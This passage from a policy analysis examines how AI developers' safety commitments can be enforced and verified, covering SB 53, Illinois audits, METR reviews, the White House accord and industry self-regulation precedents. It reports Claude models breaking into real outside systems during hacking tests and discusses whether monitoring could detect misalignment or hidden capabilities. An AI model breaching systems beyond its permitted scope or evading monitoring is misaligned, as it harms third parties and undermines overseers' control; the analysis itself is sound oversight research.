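Exempting honest mistakes would also work. The developer would then promise five weeks of testing and carry out all five, for any penalty of $3 million or more. SB 53's duty to comply has no such exemption.

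SB 53's fines are far too small to produce most of these effects. If each missed week counted as a separate violation, the expected fine of $250,000 from the earlier calculation would reduce promised testing to 7.75 weeks and raise actual testing to 2.2 weeks. The record fits this prediction. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of the changes made to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect weakened them, compared with 72 per cent of those made afterwards. This is weak evidence because it comes from only a dozen revisions, but it gives no sign that the Act has made companies weaken their commitments faster.

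The model assumes that the value of a promise stays the same when the law changes. But customers might trust an enforceable promise more, and enforcement could then lead companies to promise more rather than less. A legal minimum could lead companies to promise less if customers came to assume that every lawful AI model was safe enough. Microsoft's explanation for halving the frequency of its reviews suggests that companies sometimes treat the legal minimum as a target.

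Someone also has to choose the minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. That would let regulators use what careful firms have learned without leaving each firm to decide whether to follow those practices.

### Does it help to make firms write plans?

Evidence from other industries suggests that requiring firms to plan can improve results even if the law lets them decide what goes in the plan. In the early 1990s, several American states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. The laws generally did not require factories to carry out their plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in toxic releases between the 14 states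 with such laws and the rest of the country. The laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30 per cent in releases, but the effect was no longer detectable after about six years.

The plants reported their own releases, and they could stop reporting a chemical once their use of it fell below a threshold. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that this threshold could explain as much as 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The original result is still encouraging, because the comparison states had the same federal reporting rules.

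The benefits of having factories study their own chemical use may not carry over well to frontier AI. Factories often find waste, and cutting it saves money, whereas a developer that studies its model may find a reason to delay a profitable release. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons misuse, which suggests that planning can change what a developer does, but this is the company's own account.

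Since 1991 California has required employers to have a written programme for preventing workplace injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, examined what happened after inspections. Employers cited only for lacking the document showed no clear improvement. When inspectors looked beyond the document and cited an employer for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Inspectors rarely looked beyond the document. The two groups of employers may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the benefit comes from checking what a firm does rather than whether it has a plan.

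### What enforcement cures and what it worsens

Enforcement works best against a company that makes a clear promise and ignores it. It forces the company either to test as promised or to admit publicly that it will not. Both outcomes are better than pure self-regulation, which lets the company keep a reputation for testing without doing the tests.

Enforcement makes vague wording and high thresholds more attractive to companies, because both reduce the risk of a penalty. It also gives a company a reason to amend a promise it finds hard to keep before breaking it, unless the law delays the change. Enforcement doesn't affect clauses that allow a company to match its rivals, since a company that uses one is complying with its framework. Larger fines would worsen most of these problems if the law changed nothing else.

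The remedies have to come from outside the developer's own framework. SB 1047 would have addressed vagueness by requiring commitments precise enough for an outsider to check. A minimum standard limits how far a company can lower its thresholds, amend its promises or follow a careless rival. With both requirements in place, legislators could raise the penalties for deliberate breaches without giving developers as much reason to promise less.

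## How a regulator can find out whether a developer kept its word

A fine deters a developer only if someone outside the company can find out what the developer did. Most of the evidence stays inside the company, in test logs, internal messages and the memories of the people who approved a release. The state laws on frontier AI provide six ways to obtain some of it.

| Channel | What comes out | What the company can hold back |
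|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | A summary of the risk tests and their results at each release | Trade secrets, sensitive security details and the underlying data |
| Incident reports | Notice of a serious incident within days of its discovery | Anything below the legal threshold |
| Confidential summaries of in-house risk | A summary of the company's own assessments, normally every three months | The assessments themselves |
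| Employees | Whatever a member of staff knows and is willing to tell | Anything that person never saw |
| Subpoenas | The records that the Attorney General asks for | Legally privileged records and anything the request does not cover |
| Audits, in Illinois from 2028 | An outside firm's opinion on whether the developer complied | Redacted parts of the published opinion |

### "Trust but verify"

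California's approach goes back to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. Governor Newsom had asked outside experts for advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the report. The group wanted companies to disclose more and outsiders to check those disclosures. It also favoured whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation.

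*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies then verify what the developers claim. The disclosures should also give legislators evidence for later laws. Without that evidence, legislators may entrench a bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

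SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The Act requires no audits and gives no official the power to enter a laboratory or test a model. The Carnegie paper calls the Act a first step and says California should build up its capacity for evaluating models.

They also count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Every channel is more useful when a promise is precise, because a single calendar entry can then reveal a breach. If the promise is vague, even complete records may not settle whether the company kept it. No California agency approves frameworks, so the state would have to press for detail through guidance or through the cases the Attorney General chooses to bring.

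### Published reports

An outsider can compare a model report with the company's framework and notice what is missing, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's risk tiers. Errors in the report are much harder to notice.

METR (2026) found such an error when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to be strong evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone who read only a summary would have had little chance of spotting the miscount.

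Companies can also be unaware of their own lapses. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the public learned of the gap only because the company found it and chose to describe it.

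### Incident reports

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so the state depends on how hard the developer looks. Even a sincere search can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

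Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. A less careful developer would have stopped after the first search and had one fewer incident to report. A regulator can partly correct for this by asking each developer how it searches for incidents as well as what it has found.

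SB 53 might not have required a report on any of the four incidents, since its definition also excluded the Hugging Face hack, which injured nobody. But the Act lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state even if the developer stayed silent, as long as it noticed the attack and knew whose model had carried it out.

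Once reports arrive, someone has to decide which to pursue. The Carnegie paper lists this triage as another of California's early design choices and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Ranking reports only by the damage done would be a mistake, because it could hide a shared cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation. Read separately, each report would look like an isolated mistake. An agency that grouped reports by cause could see that the partner's other customers may be exposed and warn them.

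SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. This confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing when a company hasn't reported an incident they know about.

### Confidential summaries of in-house risk

A developer's most capable model may be unreleased. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an internal "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned about it because Anthropic's voluntary policy calls for such reports. Under SB 53 alone, the information would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary, and only if the company had assessed the model's risks.

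An official who reads the summary also needs a commitment to compare it with. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document by saying the company needs flexibility. He has a point about technical methods, which change quickly, but flexibility is a weaker reason not to promise, for instance, that a named executive will review the risk assessment before staff begin to use a new model. If Calvin is right, a summary could reveal reckless internal use and still leave the Attorney General with no broken promise to act on.

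The summary goes to an emergency agency, so its value depends on whether that agency has staff who can recognise a worrying result and tell the Attorney General. A materially false summary would break the Act's ban on misleading statements, but proving it false would require evidence from another source.

### Employees, and the dismissals at OpenAI

An employee can tell the state things that aren't in any document, such as that a manager cut a test short and recorded it as complete. California and Illinois both protect certain employees who report serious dangers, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, employees in Illinois can also call the state's Workplace Rights Hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

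Employees also talk to outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI shows that this can be risky. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

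Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

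Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A developer has good reasons to control some information, such as details of unpatched security flaws that criminals could use. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know.

SB 53 would offer little protection to an employee in that position. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. An engineer who wants to tell an evaluator that a test result is misleading has to trust the employer to tolerate it, even though the evaluator may understand the problem better than any state official. A legislature could fix this by protecting good-faith disclosures to any evaluator or auditor the developer has engaged, with an exception for details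 that would help an attacker.

### Subpoenas

The state can subpoena records that a company would never volunteer, but it has to know what to ask for. Judging by the scale of Anthropic's search for incidents, a demand for every transcript of unsafe behaviour would produce millions of files, and the state would have no staff to read them. A narrow request works better. For example, if a framework requires a safety committee to approve each release, the Attorney General can ask for the minutes of one meeting.

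Regulators usually base narrow requests on a tip or a gap in a published report, so subpoenas depend on the other channels. Subpoenas are also slow if the company resists, as the Attorney General says OpenAI has done over the Hugging Face hack. Getting a court to order the company to hand over more could take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model in question.

Some test logs may no longer exist, because SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the documents a developer publishes but not the logs behind them. Extending the rule to those logs would cost developers little and make later investigations much easier.

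### Two questions for an auditor

An auditor can check compliance, meaning whether the developer followed its framework, or adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough to control the danger. A developer that promised only to give its model a written test on hacking, and did so, would pass a compliance audit but should fail an adequacy audit.

Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor assesses only whether a developer has *substantially* complied with its own commitments. A developer that carried out 49 of its 50 promised steps might satisfy the auditor even if the step it skipped was the one most likely to have stopped a release.

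Compliance is the easier question because the framework supplies the standard, but some commitments are hard to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the investigators' competence.

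Her argument is convincing for claims such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", about which an auditor could only offer another opinion. It applies much less to promises about procedure. An auditor with access to the company's records can already find out whether outside testers had a model for eight weeks, who approved its release and whether the published test scores match the logs. Illinois's audits are likely to be most useful for checking promises of this kind. MultiState observes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require.

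### What METR could and could not confirm

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments by agreement, without any legal power to demand information. In the assessment METR examined in October 2026, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this argument on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if misalignment did occur.

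Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

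Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do great harm, a regulator can learn little from the finding about the next, more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that the internal report was accurate, because they did not examine the underlying records for their review. They did see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the published report would have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

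Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for later reviews. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

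A review published in November drew on much more evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the same risk report and extensive internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

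A finding that it is plausible a model has crossed a threshold would not prove a breach of a duty that begins only when the model has actually crossed it, but it could be enough under a rule worded like Anthropic's 2025 rule on weapons.

METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable concern, since a faster race would add to the danger. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but other scientists cannot check its reasoning as Cotra would like. A regulator entitled to the full version could check that reasoning without helping Anthropic's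 rivals.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR's access depends on the companies it evaluates. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could review and edit the summary, as METR (2026) disclosed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn. An evaluator in that position may worry that companies will refuse it access after a harsh review.

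The best evidence on how such dependence affects an auditor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reported the results in 2013. Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to obtain a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants could pick a lenient one, and fees were often too low to cover a proper set of measurements.

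Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then visited some plants unannounced to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

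Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

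Emissions at the plants under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. An honest report could lead the regulator to shut these plants down or cut off their water and electricity.

### How far Gujarat's lesson transfers

A developer that can choose its auditor has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient one. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and SB 315 also screens auditors for conflicts of interest. But in Gujarat, wanting a factory's business again the next year was enough to lead auditors to misreport its pollution. A conflict-of-interest rule does not remove that motive if the developer still chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee.

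Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could help create a profession that hardly exists yet. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A public agency could assign auditors, who would be paid a fixed fee from a charge on developers like the one that will fund New York's new AI office.

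Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat because so few people are qualified. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, for example, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another writer has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Even with only three or four capable audit firms, assignment by an agency would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but each new auditor might need months to learn the company's systems. Assigning a firm for one non-renewable term of several years would preserve some of that knowledge without giving the firm a reason to please the developer.

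The repeat measurements depended on each reading having a right answer, so that two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Rechecking would therefore work for promises about procedure and for tests that someone else can rerun, but not for an overall judgment of risk.

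Even there, the choice of what to recheck matters. If a second auditor rechecks each entry in a report with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false entries is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each entry has a one in five chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten entries has an 89 per cent chance of being caught, but one who falsifies a single entry has only a 20 per cent chance. In an AI audit, that single entry could be the test result that determines whether the developer releases a model. Gujarat's engineers could reasonably sample at random because pollution readings are fairly alike, but a second auditor checking an AI developer should always repeat the few tests on which the release depended.

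## Industry bodies under government supervision

A developer's competitors understand its technology better than any agency does. In some industries, companies use that knowledge to set a common standard and enforce it on one another, usually through a body that they fund and the government supervises. Six AI companies moved toward such an arrangement at the White House in September 2026, but they have not created a body. American stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies have tried similar arrangements, with very different results.

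### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's official term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

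1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on the findings.

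American public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But accountants apply standards that their clients did not write, and since 2002 federal law has provided for a separate board to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A developer could therefore pass even if its controls called for only a written test of its model's hacking ability. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

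The accord has no penalty and no enforcer. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the published text contains none. Under the accord, the companies have no right to inspect one another and no duty to share what their auditors find. They agreed only to meet regularly to update standards and best practices.

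The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also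 "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the audit. That is harmless if the auditors spend the month learning how the company works, but Stan points out that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could meet every deadline without having any audit results.

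The accord could still matter in court. Six leading developers have put in writing that a frontier company should have an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Someone suing a developer that had neither could cite the accord as evidence that the industry considers both reasonable precautions. A signatory that advertised its compliance without hiring an auditor would also risk a deception case. The FTC has pursued companies that falsely claimed to belong to self-regulatory privacy schemes, and in 2014 it acted against TRUSTe, a certifier that had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it advertised. However, Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

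### Voluntary reviews and stalled proposals

The accord followed an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. In August, officials met the largest developers to go over a framework for these reviews but did not publish it, so companies that cannot read it cannot prepare for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). Five Democratic senators also wrote a letter criticising the "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration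 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy too.

The reviews are not fully voluntary in practice. Fortune reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before allowing them back. After that, other developers had good reason to cooperate, because the government might act against them too. But without a published standard, they could not tell what would satisfy it.

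The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own members. Forcing developers to join one would probably have required an act of Congress. On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

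In the Senate that same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory reviews. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz of Texas did (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is little evidence of how a full vote would have gone. But bipartisan talks on a safety bill had also stalled, according to a report that morning (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), so the companies had little reason to expect a federal law soon when they signed the accord.

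### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, examines its members' books, and fines or expels those that break the rules. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for failures that included misleading its customers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

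The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, normally after public comment, and the SEC can change them on its own initiative. The industry therefore contributes its knowledge to the rules but doesn't make the final decision on them. A firm can also appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC.

This supervision is partly a constitutional requirement. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably could not hold such power without government review. An AI body with the power to shut a developer down would need a public agency like the SEC to supervise it.

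Even with these powers, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed badly in the 1990s. It ran the Nasdaq stock market and was responsible for policing its dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A 1994 study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, which investors paid for on every trade, at a quarter of a dollar or more.

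The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had neglected its duty to police the market and that the dealers had too much influence over the association. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and to give outsiders more control of its board. Christie and Schultz had discovered the pattern because dealers' quotes were available to researchers. If AI developers agreed among themselves to ignore a weakness in their tests, outsiders would have no comparable data.

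FINRA's strongest penalty, expulsion, would also be hard to use in frontier AI. Customers hardly notice when one of 3,300 brokerages closes, but a body with six members would hesitate to expel one that millions of people and several government departments rely on. Fines that rise with revenue, or a temporary ban on releasing new models, would be more credible threats.

### Nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees explained their motive in the title of his 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*. The public and the government would blame the whole industry for a second accident, so every utility had a stake in how the worst one ran its reactors.

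A shared stake is not enough to make companies police one another. To take invented figures, suppose one AI developer's careless testing adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each of its five rivals $3 billion in lost business and new restrictions. Each rival then expects to lose $30 million, so none would pay for a $50 million inspection alone. Together they expect to lose $150 million, so it would be worth splitting the cost at $10 million each. The accord's signatories would need a common body to collect the money and carry out the inspection, which the accord does not provide.

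INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to each plant about every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work and then grades the plant. INPO gives its report confidentially to the utility's chief executive. In the system Rees studied, chief executives also learned how their plants compared at a yearly meeting, where a poor grade was embarrassing. Grades can also affect a plant's insurance premiums, and the utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership.

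Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's top executives left. Rees's account suggests that INPO gained much of its influence from the regulator, because an executive who ignored a private warning from INPO risked a public order from the commission.

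Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO's founding, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. INPO and government inspectors also missed damage for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential so that utilities will be frank. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports from the public. Confidentiality works reasonably well when a regulator has its own inspectors at every plant. In frontier AI, where no agency has inspectors inside the labs, confidential peer reviews could leave the public with less information than it gets now.

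The utilities also had an advantage over AI developers because most of them were local monopolies in INPO's early years. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct competitor's methods. Specialists who don't work for any developer could do the inspections instead, but they would know less about how a frontier laboratory operates.

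It is also uncertain how much one AI developer's failure would harm the others. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, which suggests that people hold the industry responsible as a group. A catastrophe could bring restrictions on every developer. But after a smaller failure, such as a hack, customers may switch to a rival, which gives rivals less reason to help prevent such failures.

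### Chemical companies

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to accept its principles and follow codes of practice on issues such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. They reported their own progress. The programme at first required no outside checks and had no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

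Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each release by its toxicity. They compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business, and tracked how members and non-members changed over time.

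Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties, which meant a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

The comparison does not prove that the programme slowed its members down, because companies chose whether to join and those that did might have improved slowly anyway. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants elsewhere and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted releases by about 16 per cent.

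In a companion study, however, the same two economists estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while routine pollution mostly affects the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, an accord without penalties might do more to improve their protection against theft of their models, which would hurt the company, than against misuse that injures strangers.

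The trade association later required its members to get outside certification. The White House accord improves on the original Responsible Care by having an outside auditor from the start.

### How the accord compares

The three precedents differ most in what happens to a company that stays out or ignores the rules.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
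| Can a company stay out? | Almost never, by law | Not easily, because the industry's insurer requires membership | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Yes |
| Who checks its conduct? | FINRA's examiners | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities | The company itself | An auditor the company hires |
| What does it risk by falling short? | Fines or expulsion | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the regulator's attention | Very little | Bad publicity |
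| What is the government's role? | The SEC approves the rules and reviews penalties | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut the plant | None in the programme | A task force agrees dates with the companies |

The experience of FINRA and INPO suggests that an industry body needs members who cannot easily leave, inspectors whom the inspected company does not choose, and penalties that are worse for a company than complying. It also needs a government agency that can step in when the body protects its members. The Nasdaq scandal shows why such an agency matters even when a body has the other three features.

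The accord meets none of these conditions fully. Companies can stay out, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had joined the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in 2023. Chinese developers, which make the best models that anyone can download, are also outside it. A signatory can leave without losing a licence or its insurance. The accord also does not set a common standard yet, because the "minimum internal standards" due in January could differ between companies.

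The export controls that the government used against Anthropic give it a credible threat, but it has not tied that threat to the accord. The government's independence is also open to doubt. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. For now, pressure from the states is more predictable, particularly from Illinois's compulsory audits, as long as Congress does not displace them.

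The companies could fix some of these weaknesses without a law. They could agree on one set of minimum controls, pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors, and let the auditors tell the other signatories about serious failures. Insurers could then charge developers with poor results more. Making membership compulsory would still require an act of Congress.

### Antitrust limits

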